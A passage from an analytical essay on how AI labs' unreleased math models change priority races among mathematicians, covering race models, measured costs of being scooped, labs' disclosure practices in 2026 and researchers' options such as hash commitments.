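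Economists call such races memoryless. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) cites several patent-race models from around 1980 that make the same assumption. The table gives the chance of winning for a researcher who needs 30 days on average.

| Lab's average time | No head start | 14-day head start | 30-day head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 39% | 64% |
| 4 days | 12% | 45% | 68% |
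| 8 days | 21% | 50% | 71% |
| 30 days | 50% | 69% | 82% |

Four days is close to the 88 hours that OpenAI's September run took. That run led the science journalist Elise Cutts to argue, in *OpenAI is turning math into a pay-to-win game* (2026), that money now buys results in mathematics. But the run succeeded, and an average that included the problems OpenAI failed to solve would be much longer.

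The lab's speed matters less once the researcher has a substantial head start. If a private model lets the lab finish in four days instead of eight, her chance of finishing first falls by only five or six percentage points when she has a 14-day head start. Without a head start, the same change nearly halves her chance.

The memoryless assumption suits a search for an idea that might come on any day, but not long, routine work. If she knows that she needs exactly 30 days, a 14-day head start leaves her 16 days of work, and she has only about a 2% chance of finishing before a lab that takes four days on average. With two days of work left, her chance is 61%. For this kind of work, she will probably lose the race if a leak comes before the last few days.

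The formula also assumes that the lab continues until somebody wins, but its model may be unable to solve the problem. If the model has the 17% chance of success from the earlier rumour example, and the researcher is sure to finish eventually, her chance of winning without a head start is about 85% instead of 12%. A lab may also give up. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) studies a race in which investors do not know whether an innovation is feasible. If results arrive immediately, the investors invest at a constant rate until their shared belief in success falls to a threshold, and then stop for good. If results arrive late enough, they alternate between periods of falling investment and complete breaks. A researcher who outlasts a lab's first attempt may therefore be fairly safe until a better model or a new rumour gives the lab a reason to try again.

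Even if she keeps quiet, a lab working through a list of problems may soon reach hers. If the lab reaches it at a random time, after 90 days on average, her chance of winning is about 78%. If the average is 30 days, her chance is 56%. Both are much better than the 12% she would have if she tipped off the lab on her first day.

The two finishing times are not really independent either, because both sides read the same papers and may use related models. If her approach can't work, the lab will probably fail with it too. If a new public model makes her problem easy, the lab has probably had a model at least as good for weeks.

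Finally, publishing one theorem starts the race for its sequel, as Stadlmann found within days. Everyone can start work on the sequel the day the paper appears, so the researcher's chance of winning the second race is back to 12%, apart from the advantage of understanding her own method. She can raise that chance by keeping the theorem to herself while she works on the sequel. Suppose rivals would find the first theorem independently after 90 days on average. If she holds it back for 14 days, there is a 14% risk that a rival finds it in that time, but her chance at the sequel rises from 12% to about 42%. On these invented figures, the delay is worthwhile for her if the sequel matters to her at least half as much as the first theorem, though other mathematicians have to wait two more weeks for the result.

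### The researcher's dilemma

A mathematician who has a proof must choose how long to spend improving the paper. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models this choice with two researchers who each have a breakthrough at a random time and keep it secret. An idea becomes more valuable as it matures, but a researcher gets that value only if she publishes first, and she does not know whether the other has had a breakthrough.

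In the simplest case, the chance of a breakthrough stays constant and both researchers are equally good. If *V*(*m*) is the value of the paper after *m* days of work on it, and *λ* is the rival's daily chance of a breakthrough, she should publish when

$$\frac{V'(m)}{V(m)} = \lambda.$$

The left side is the percentage that one more day adds to the paper's value. Suppose another day's work adds 10% after a week but only 1% after two months. If the rival's daily chance is 1%, she should work on the paper for two months. If it is 10%, she should publish after a week, even though the paper would still be improving quickly.

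In the working-paper version, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2013) use Charles Darwin as their example. He wanted to give a complete account of natural selection but feared losing priority if he took too long. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a manuscript containing the same theory, and Darwin decided to publish a sketch of about a dozen pages. The Linnean Society heard papers by both men on the same day.

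Better tools can lengthen or shorten the time spent on a paper. If researchers get better at finding ideas, each is more likely to be scooped, so they publish sooner and quality falls. Getting better at developing ideas makes each extra day of work more valuable, so they wait longer and quality rises. AI may do both, but so far it seems to help more with finding proofs than with explaining them. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who helped write a human version of the unit distance proof, told The Washington Post that the best AI models explain the easy parts at length and the hard parts briefly. As long as AI helps more with finding proofs than with explaining them, the model of competing researchers predicts more rushed papers.

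Bobtcheff and colleagues also consider an unequal race between a "hare", who has breakthroughs more often, and a "tortoise". The hare spends longer on each idea because a slow opponent is less of a threat, and the tortoise's papers get worse as the gap between them widens. On this account, we would expect a lab to publish polished work while academics rush, but in September both sides rushed. The model may not fit that case, because OpenAI knew that Buckmaster was about to publish, whereas the researchers in the model never know whether anyone else is close.

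Some evidence comes from mathematics itself. After 1992, many highly skilled Soviet mathematicians began competing with Americans. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite Borjas and Doran, who found that American mathematicians whose subjects overlapped most with the newcomers' then published much less, and that the papers they did publish received fewer citations. This fits the prediction about tortoises. But the newcomers also competed for jobs and journal space, which could have had the same effect without anyone rushing a paper.

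### What a scoop costs

The best measurements come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They have to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before a journal will publish the paper. The archive keeps the structure hidden, usually for two to six months, until around the time of publication. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the upload and release dates to find teams that had finished the same structure without seeing each other's work. It found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

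A losing team had already finished its work, so it would have published first if the other team had not existed. Hill and Stein could barely predict the winners from a team's experience or its university's prestige, although the winners were not random. They found that losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning ones. Losing papers were also nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6% less likely to be published at all. On average, the losing paper still received 44% of the pair's citations.

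Losing a race did more damage to people early in their careers. Their later work received 34% fewer citations, compared with 16% fewer for experienced scientists. When a well-known laboratory beat an unknown one, it received 65% of the citations, but an unknown laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. If this holds in mathematics, a doctoral student who loses to a famous company may have trouble getting noticed for her own version, even if she finished only days later.

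Scientists greatly overestimate these risks. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine they had just submitted a paper. On average, they put the chance of being scooped before publication at 27%, but the archive's records suggest about 3%. They also expected to lose 59% of their citations if scooped, nearly three times the measured loss. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025).

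The 3% figure is less reassuring for a mathematician, because it comes from races between laboratories, none of which could finish a structure in four days. Hill and Stein also note that a second experiment has some value as a replication, which may bring a losing paper more attention than it would get in pure mathematics. A second proof that uses the same idea may be worth very little, although one that uses a different idea can still be important.

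Losing teams could also change their plans. Teams that lost after collecting their data but before uploading a structure took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost after uploading. The teams that lost before uploading added more structures, wrote more about what the protein does, and used the winner's results. Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun did something similar in August. After OpenAI's model used their work to construct a non-sofic group, they quickly published a paper that simplified and built on the result, according to The Washington Post.

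### What haste costs

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used the same archive to test whether competition makes work worse. The archive records how detailed each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data, so they could measure quality without relying on citations. They defined a structure's potential as the number of citations they predicted it would receive, based on facts that scientists knew before starting work on it, such as the type of protein and how much others had written about the protein.

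Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be part of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished them more than two months faster, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins may be harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose task was to fill gaps in the archive. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures and had less reason to race. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but much less steeply. Using these groups as a baseline, Hill and Stein attribute about 0.4 standard deviations of the difference in quality to competition. The groups also released their structures over a year sooner on average, mainly because they did not wait until they had written a paper.

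Later teams eventually made up for most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

They also ran a survey experiment in which scientists read about an imaginary project and said how long they would take to finish it. Structural biologists planned to spend 11 months if they had read that a competitor was very likely, and 17 months if they had read that one was very unlikely. Those expecting a competitor also planned slightly fewer checks. The pattern was mostly the same across more than 8,000 responses from ten fields, including structural biology, ecology and optics, but the survey did not cover mathematics.

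According to Hill and Stein, this effect requires that researchers agree on which problems matter, that finishing second carries a real penalty, and that more time makes the work better. Mathematics meets the first condition unusually well because its famous problems are on public lists. More time improves explanations, as the rushed Euler papers showed, but not the correctness of a theorem that Lean has already checked.

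### Open data and a private rival

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. In 1996, its leaders agreed that the main laboratories would put new stretches of sequence online within a day. Two years later, the biologist Craig Venter started a competing company, Celera Genomics, which planned to finish first and sell access to its database. Celera could combine all the public laboratories' data with its own, but the public laboratories could not see Celera's data.

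The public project kept sharing its data, sped up its work, and decided to produce a rough draft before the finished sequence. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published separate papers in February 2001. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera's draft had depended heavily on the project's data, but Celera's scientists disputed this. The public laboratories completed a much better version in 2003.

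The public project's openness probably helped Celera in the race, but it ensured that nobody had to pay the company to read the human genome. The economist Heidi Williams later found that genes Celera had held under its own terms for a time led to 20 to 30% less follow-up research and product development than comparable genes that had always been public. The public project achieved its main purpose, even though it had to share the announcement.

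A mathematician with half a proof can't easily copy the genome project's strategy. The project could respond to a rival by running more sequencing machines, and each stretch of DNA was useful by itself, but half a proof may be useful mainly to whoever finishes it. The case for sharing is stronger when the partial result is a theorem that others can use, or when the researcher cares more about getting the answer than about who finds it.

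### What a researcher can do

Secrecy preserves a researcher's head start only while nobody talks. It also prevents colleagues from finding her mistakes or telling her that someone else is working on the same problem. These are serious drawbacks for a project that will take years, and a lab may take up the problem anyway. Secrecy makes the most sense near the end of a project, when she needs little help and a leak could still let someone else finish first.

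**Early posting** works best for a partial result that is a theorem in its own right, because nobody else can then claim priority for it, and works badly if people will mainly remember the missing step. Journals could reduce the harm of being scooped. Hill and Stein note that some biology journals now offer a grace period for submitting a paper after a rival has published the same finding.

**A dated commitment** lets her prove when she had the argument without revealing it. She runs her file through a hash function, a program that turns it into a short string of characters, and posts the string. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, but once she releases the file, anyone can run the same program and check that the strings match. The organisers of First Proof did something similar by posting encrypted solutions. Tao described this as reviving a practice from the time of the mathematician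 Carl Friedrich Gauss.

A commitment shows that she had a particular file on a particular date, but not that the proof in it was correct. It may not win her priority, since science gives credit partly for disclosing a result first and a string of characters doesn't reveal the result. If commitments did win priority, people could withhold results for years and claim them as soon as somebody else published. A commitment is more useful as evidence that she worked independently. It is safer to post the string without comment, because naming the theorem would tell every lab that it can be proved.

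**A Lean certificate** published before the paper gives her a stronger claim, since anyone can immediately check that the theorem is proved. But it also contains the whole argument. Machine-written Lean code is hard for people to read, while a lab can ask its model to explain it, so the certificate hides the idea better from her colleagues than from the competitor she is worried about. She could instead ask someone she trusts to run the code privately, then publish only the theorem statement and a hash of the proof.

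For some results, a researcher can publish the answer and withhold the method. In August, The Washington Post reported that Alpöge had announced a result in a post on X of 24,000 characters, all plus or minus signs. They described perpendicular vectors, which he had found with help from Claude, that point to the corners of a 668-dimensional cube. This appears to be the Hadamard matrix of order 668 that Epoch AI lists among its open problems. The full matrix has 446,224 entries, so the post can have held only part of it or a compressed description. If the construction is correct, he has priority without having explained his method.

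A competitor would learn from the post that such a matrix exists, but not how to find the next one, so he also kept his head start on follow-up work. This only works when the answer is an object that people can check directly, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he also announced on social media, according to Understanding AI. A proof that no such object exists has to include the argument. Once a researcher has posted the answer, nobody may have much reason to write the explanation later. The mathematician David Bessis asked The Washington Post what incentives people would have to "sort out the mess" after a viral post.

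**Open collaboration** gives up the head start in exchange for speed. The earlier bound of 246 on gaps between primes came from Polymath, a project in which mathematicians worked together on public websites. In the race against a four-day lab, collaborators would have to make the researcher about six times faster to match the value of a 14-day head start. Few groups can speed her up that much, but a collaborator may supply an idea she would never have had. Open work makes most sense when she is stuck, because her head start is worth little if she would not have finished alone.

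**Joining a lab**, or working with one on a single problem, spares a researcher from racing that lab and gives her access to its model and compute. But the company may decide what she can publish and when, and rival labs may treat her as a competitor. Buckmaster's account of the September calls suggests that Alpöge's job at Anthropic was a liability even on a project that both men called private. In *Mathematicians need to act*, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology urges colleagues to refuse such jobs and partnerships, along with free subscriptions and unpaid checking of AI proofs. She argues that the companies still need mathematicians to validate their results and give them prestige, so refusing collectively would put some pressure on them. A researcher who refused alone would mostly end up working with weaker tools.

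### Whether mathematicians now share less

The Caltech student also gives one of the clearest arguments for secrecy. She has an unpublished strategy for proving what she calls a very interesting result. She would happily tell another mathematician about it, because that person would need three to six months and about 70 pages to write it up, and colleagues would think badly of anyone who scooped a young researcher that way. But she guesses that a frontier model could do the same work for about $200. She also believes that people who ask AI for new theorems can scoop others by accident, and says she already knows of cases.

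How easily an idea can be copied may explain why fields differ in how much they share. Hill and Stein report that 80% of the structural biologists they surveyed rarely or never circulate findings before a journal publishes them. Historians of the field attribute this secrecy to projects being both expensive and easy to imitate once someone has done the hard part. Mathematics used to be different because an outsider who heard a good idea still had months of work to do. If the student's estimate is even roughly right, mathematicians have lost that protection for some problems and now have the same reason for secrecy as structural biologists.

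The Intrinsic Perspective's *Culture becomes a dark forest* extends the argument to every subject. The "dark forest" comes from a novel by Liu Cixin, in which civilisations hide because any that reveals itself risks destruction. Anderson uses the same image for mathematics, but he still posted the prompts, transcripts and unverified papers from his experiment on open problems. He hopes that showing the whole process will persuade sceptics of what current models can do, and he thinks this is the right way to run such experiments. He had little to lose because, by his own account, he contributed almost nothing to the mathematics, whereas someone who has spent a year on an idea takes a much larger risk by working in public.

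Others care less about who finishes first. They think a completed proof adds to knowledge whoever finds it, and that mathematicians can then work on understanding and using it. Thom and Kun's follow-up paper is good evidence for this. Thom said the concepts emerged as people engaged with the machine's proof. But that depended on two specialists willing to do the work. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, one of the organisers of the Leiden Declaration, warned that a proof nobody understands does not become part of the literature. Fewer researchers may become specialists if they expect labs to take the results.

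Nobody seems to have published data on whether mathematicians have become more secretive. Tao's warning was about incentives, the Caltech student describes her own choice and what she expects of others, and the rushed releases by Buckmaster and Alpöge are a single case. Fear of being scooped is also an unreliable guide to the risk, as the survey of structural biologists showed.

Fewer seminar talks about work in progress, or a longer gap between the first public mention of an idea and the paper, would suggest that mathematicians are withholding more. Preprint counts would not settle the question, because AI can increase the number of finished papers while people talk less about unfinished ones. A survey could also ask mathematicians whether, in the past year, they have withheld something they would previously have shared. Seminar programmes and conference abstracts are already public, so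 a study could start with those.

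## What AI labs disclose about results from unreleased models

A mathematician deciding whether to spend another year on a problem often can't find out whether an AI lab has already solved it. In 2026, labs varied widely in how much they disclosed about what their private models had done. OpenAI sometimes released the proof of one result while withholding the proof of another that it announced the same day. The table sorts these disclosures into five levels.

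| Level | What outsiders learn | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | nothing | OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, 9 September to 26 October |
| Existence | that the lab has solved problems, but not which ones | OpenAI's September claim of more than 100 solved problems |
| Result without its method | which problem, and what the answer is | the Yang–Mills result, 26 October to 10 November |
| Result with its proof | the whole argument, in prose, in Lean or both | unit distance (May), ten results from Astra (August), Navier–Stokes (September), the Riemann hypothesis (November) |
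| Result with prompts, cost and failures | how the lab got the result, and how often it fails | no large release so far; OpenAI's 722 manuscripts (October) come closest, but without the prompts |

Nobody outside a lab can observe the first level while it lasts. Outsiders know about OpenAI's silence on Yang–Mills only because the company later gave the date of the proof.

Claims without proofs can also contain errors that a proof would immediately reveal. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) reports that the model had taken the answers from the internet and that the post has since disappeared.

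### Ten results from Astra

On 1 August, about five weeks before customers could use Astra, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of it. They included the first non-sofic group, better bounds on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space, and a proof that a basic problem about grids of points is hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI released a Lean proof of each result and the model's account of how it found the argument. Staff prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The company took responsibility for their correctness but did not claim human authorship, saying that doing so would misrepresent how the proofs came about. Willison called this a decent level of transparency but wanted to see the prompts.

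The token cost of roughly $2,000 on OpenAI's page is a total for all ten results, or $200 each on average, and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also treats it as a total. If it were a limit for each problem, as Willison thought, the total could be as high as $20,000. Either way, the figure covers only finding the solutions and excludes the manuscripts, the Lean proofs and every failed attempt. It is also based on GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. At Astra's prices, the same tokens would have cost about $4,000.

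The complaints that followed were mostly about credit. OpenAI had first said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University told Scientific American that the ball-packing proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented it as its own. He said this pointed to research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the earlier ideas behind the non-sofic group, but he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI reworded its announcement and promised small updates to the paper.

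Another dispute concerned the permanent, a quantity computed from an *n* × *n* table of numbers, much like the determinant but without minus signs. OpenAI's model had proved that computing it takes at least on the order of *n*² log log *n* arithmetic operations. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this the result that excited him most. A reader replied that it applied a method Baur and Strassen had published in the 1980s, and that a company had "eaten up" a good training project for a student. Another complained of having to read about 11 sections of the paper before learning that stronger bounds were already known for other functions. Aaronson asked why, if the step was so easy, nobody had improved the bound for such a famous function in decades.

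Melanie Matchett Wood, who examined the unit distance proof, had made the same complaint in May. She told Scientific American that very similar ideas already in the literature had not been credited, and that this would be professional malpractice for a human who knew of them (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

Missing citations are unfair to the people who had the ideas, and they make it harder to judge what a model can do. A reader who doesn't know that the key step in a proof comes from a 2016 paper will overestimate what the model did by itself.

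### From "more than 100" to 722 manuscripts

Later in September, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, this had taken less than a month of the model's training. The company did not name the problems or say when it would publish the solutions.

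The results came out on 6 October as 722 manuscripts in 372 "families" of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most striking claims. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many computing problems. Another is a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The latter statement is a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros of interest have real part exactly 1/2.

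About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that results without one might contain errors. The day after the release, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI keeps the earlier versions public, so anyone can see what changed.

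OpenAI disclosed more about its method this time. It said it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company named two exceptions to its usual procedure, the work on the zeta function and a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture. But OpenAI did not publish its prompts, the model's name or the computing time for each problem.

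OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Drew Sutherland of MIT replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. He is objecting to OpenAI's account of how it got the proofs. Although mathematicians can check a proof without the model, nobody outside the company can check that producing it took one prompt and three hours.

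A few days earlier, Meta said that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians write six papers that solved five open problems. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) notes that the mathematicians had worked in an ordinary chat window. Unlike with an unreleased model, anyone who doubts Meta's account can put the same questions to the same product.

### Solved out of how many?

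Infobae, drawing on a report in The Observer, puts the number of problems solved in the October release at 377, or roughly 9% of about 4,000. This is only an approximate success rate, because some of the families report progress rather than a full solution and OpenAI left out results it judged too minor to publish. It is still far more informative about the model than the September figure of "more than 100".

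Without the number of attempts, a lab's successes also look cheaper than they were. If a lab solves a share *s* of the problems it tries, then the average cost of a solution, including the failures behind it, is

$$c_{\text{success}} + \frac{1-s}{s}\,c_{\text{failure}}.$$

In October there were almost ten failures for each success. If OpenAI's model also spent three hours on each failure, each solution took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, including the failures. The total was probably higher, since nearly all of the money in Epoch's tests on the Erdős problems went to failed attempts.

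Readers cannot calculate the cost of each August result because OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried. At $200 a problem, each of the ten results cost $400 if OpenAI tried 20 problems in total and $20,000 if it tried 1,000. A department with $10,000 to spend could expect 25 solutions in the first case but would probably get none in the second.

A success rate can also mislead if nobody knows how hard the problems were. In February, an earlier OpenAI model probably solved at least five of the ten First Proof questions, which mathematicians had already answered. In October, a newer and much stronger model solved 9% of its problems, all previously unsolved.

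A list of the failures would help with this. It would also let a mathematician whose problem had defeated OpenAI's model worry a little less about being scooped, at least until the next model came out. One reader of the August announcement, quoted by thezvi, hoped that OpenAI was keeping a record of everything that went wrong, which he thought would probably be more valuable to mathematics than the successes. The list would also help rivals by showing them where the model is weak.

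### The three claims of 26 October

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The first was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture grew out of a puzzle about turning a thin needle around in as little area as possible, and mathematicians had already proved it in up to three dimensions. The second was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a standard logic problem. Hundreds of computer science papers assume it. According to Infobae, OpenAI called all three results raw research data and asked outside specialists to form groups to check them. It released the model's output on the first two. As of early December, outside experts do not seem to have publicly confirmed or rejected either.

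The third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks for a proof that the theory exists, meaning that someone can construct it rigorously without approximations, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. It also claimed to have constructed two related theories, one of them a "unified completion" of the Standard Model of particle physics.

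The company said in its announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), that the model produced the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September, the day after OpenAI went public with Navier–Stokes. Because the work was so long and complex, the company then waited for the Lean version, which it finished on 16 October. It announced the result ten days later without publishing the 1,147-page proof, which it gave to a committee of five physicists under David Gross. According to Hindustan Times, the members said they wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

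On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied that the theory exists and published the roughly one million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee kept back the written proof, which its members did not claim to fully understand. Withholding it protected very little, because within hours other groups were using AI agents to turn the code back into readable documents and posting them, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*.

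The committee relented in late November and released everything, citing the controversy. It defended the delay by saying that it had received an important, unsolicited claim and had a duty to check it before passing it on. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* argues that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so the delay only stopped experts from challenging it. This seems right, because checking a paper before release protects readers from a false claim only if the claim also stays private during the check.

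As of early December, the proof is public, and the committee's finding that the Lean code matches the claim stands. The committee's assessments of the two related theories are still very incomplete. It is also disputed whether OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem. The official description of the problem excludes "weak existence", in which a general argument shows that some limiting object must exist but establishes few of its properties. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that OpenAI has proved only weak existence. Its author is openly hostile to the company, but he quotes the exclusion from the official text. Edward Witten, who helped write that text, called the proof a "very important milestone" when the committee approved it.

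### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and paid authors

*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on 10 August 2026, is Anthropic's most complete account of a mathematical result from a private model. A staff member had told an unreleased Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed to prove the hypothesis, but it did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy it, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Anthropic released Claude's paper with the account, along with a Lean proof and a short note for experts by two of the company's mathematicians. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, had examined the paper. Anthropic also said that it did not expect the method to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

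This disclosure is better than most of OpenAI's in one respect, because readers learn what the model was trying to do and that it failed. But it describes a single failure without giving the total number. Anthropic had disclosed the token cost and some of the prompt wording for its project on weaknesses in cryptography, which it announced in late July.

Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, has announced other results from Claude. He announced the Jacobian counterexample in a post on X that drew more than 20 million views, according to Fortune (2026), and his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on his own website. Anthropic's own practice is hard to determine because the company can treat such announcements as an employee's private affair.

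Alpöge found the Riemann proof late on 15 November. Because Anthropic was about to float on the stock exchange, he asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about his own "ability to announce". He published on 20 November, the day after the flotation. Anthropic did not reply to questions, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. It is not known whether the company asked him to wait, and the work of preparing 17 million lines of code for release could also explain the five-day gap.

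He published the code with a four-page note but no paper, which made the full proof public but not the method. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof a day later. The announcement did not say which version of Claude he had used, but it was an internal one, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Terence Tao told The Observer, according to a Spanish-language report by Infobae, that Anthropic pays mathematicians to formalise and write up solutions its models have found, and that this creates another problem because the company chooses who writes the paper. The field badly needs this work, since mathematicians keep complaining that nobody explains these proofs. But whoever writes the first readable account of a famous theorem will probably get the citations and speaking invitations, and a company can give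 that opportunity to people it likes. Mathematicians who hope to be hired next also have a reason not to criticise the company.

Axios notes that Google has also reported advances in AI-driven mathematics. In the cases described earlier, Google DeepMind disclosed its results through work with outside mathematicians. Tao and his colleagues reported how many problems they tried with AlphaEvolve and how many answers it improved, so readers can calculate a success rate. Readers could not do that for OpenAI's ten results in August. Ravi Vakil's group described which part of its argument came from FullProof. In both cases, independent mathematicians saw how the system behaved, though others still can't run it.

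DeepMind's approach has the same fault that Tao sees in Anthropic's, because the company decides which mathematicians can work with the system. Joint papers also don't show what the company has solved without outsiders.

### Why a lab would disclose or keep quiet

Anthropic presented the zeta result as an example of how fast AI models are improving at mathematics. Showing this progress is a serious reason to disclose results from private models. If a lab shows only what its public products can do, governments and everyone else will judge the state of AI by systems that are weeks or months out of date. Announcing a result without a proof helps somewhat, but people have learned to discount such announcements.

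In August, OpenAI said it hoped mathematicians would engage with the results and develop the ideas through new research. They can do so only if they have the proofs. Jon Keating, vice president of the Royal Society, said at a meeting in London in the autumn that labs have to set out their results completely if mathematicians are to check them and learn from them.

Mathematicians at the meeting also complained of the opposite problem, that labs have flooded the field with papers people can hardly read. A specialist faced with five new manuscripts on her subject may need months to decide whether they are correct and important. That is a reason to write better papers, and perhaps to release them more slowly, but it doesn't justify hiding which problems are solved. OpenAI could have published a list of theorems in September with a warning that the proofs were still rough.

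But a list would have shown rivals what to try. After OpenAI named its ten problems in August, Alpöge solved half of them in a day with Claude Fable. According to thezvi, people also got both Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol to prove that non-sofic groups exist, using the ordinary chat products. So a lab that names its solved problems gives competitors problems to test their own models on, and may soon lose the appearance of a lead. A count such as "more than 100 long-standing open problems" impresses customers and investors without giving rivals specific problems to try.

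OpenAI has not said this was why it withheld the list. It may have needed time to check the proofs. But a company that mainly wants publicity tends to announce results early and release the details late, as OpenAI did in September. The critics of the Yang–Mills release suspected something similar and pointed to OpenAI's plan to go public.

Showing its strength may not always hurt a lab. Writing about the automation of AI research, thezvi argued that companies might feel less pressure to be reckless if they knew where they stood relative to one another. A lab that wrongly believes it is behind may cut corners to catch up.

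Some results should stay secret for a while, whatever the lab's motives. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, accepts temporary secrecy for a technique that could break the encryption protecting online commerce. But he strongly objects to private ownership of fundamental knowledge, and worries that people may one day have to pay for a chatbot to understand new mathematics.

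### Working on a problem that a lab has already solved

Suppose that 4,000 mathematicians are each working on one of the problems that OpenAI tried, and that the model has solved 377 of them.

Announcing that it has solved a few hundred problems, without listing them, may be worse for these mathematicians than OpenAI saying nothing. If OpenAI says nothing, 377 of them unknowingly keep working on solved problems. If it makes the announcement without a list, each mathematician has a 9% chance of working on a solved problem. That is too low for most people to give up a project, so the 377 carry on anyway, and the other 3,623 now worry as well. If OpenAI publishes a list, the 377 can stop or start studying the solutions, and the others know that they can carry on.

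The risk is probably higher for people who are close to solving a problem, because such a problem is likely to be easier for a model than the average open problem. If it is three times as likely as the average problem to be among the solved ones, the risk is about 28%. That might be enough to make the people closest to a solution rush out a partial result or abandon the project.

Researchers can lose a lot of time when a lab delays disclosing a result. Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* cites the reaction of Jake Boggan, who had spent 24 years on a conjecture that OpenAI's model reportedly proved. Quicker disclosure would have saved him only the last few weeks, but it could save much more time for a doctoral student who chose the same conjecture as a thesis topic during those weeks.

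On the Yang–Mills problem, only one side worked in the open. Alpöge and Ethan Sussman had been posting their work, including a manuscript of about a thousand pages on a three-dimensional version. They also said they had an existence proof in four dimensions, in tens of thousands of unchecked pages. OpenAI could follow their progress, but for 47 days they had no way of knowing that OpenAI already had a proof. If they had published a complete proof in early October, they would have had priority under the usual rule. OpenAI could still have said that its model found a proof on 9 September, but nobody outside the company could have confirmed the date unless OpenAI had posted a hash of the proof at the time.

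Some people outside a lab learn of its results before they are public. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* describes a workshop on AI and particle theory in the week before the announcement, where some participants apparently knew what OpenAI had but could not discuss it in public. The mathematicians whom Anthropic pays to write up solutions also know which problems have been solved. These people can drop a project that a result has made redundant, or prepare to work on the consequences of a theorem, before their colleagues have heard of it.

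Earlier notice would help other researchers even when it is bad news for them. Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun were able to simplify and extend the non-sofic result within days because OpenAI had published the proof. If OpenAI had announced in August only that it had solved ten problems in unnamed areas, they would probably have kept trying to construct a non-sofic group themselves.

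## Proposed rules on access and release

Since June 2026, mathematicians have proposed rules for AI labs, universities and one another. The worry about disclosure rests on three premises: labs have stronger models than the public, a lab learns from a researcher's disclosure what is achievable, and the lab can then finish before she does. A rule protects her only if it makes one of these premises false or removes the lab's reason to race.

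### Keeping private models off open problems

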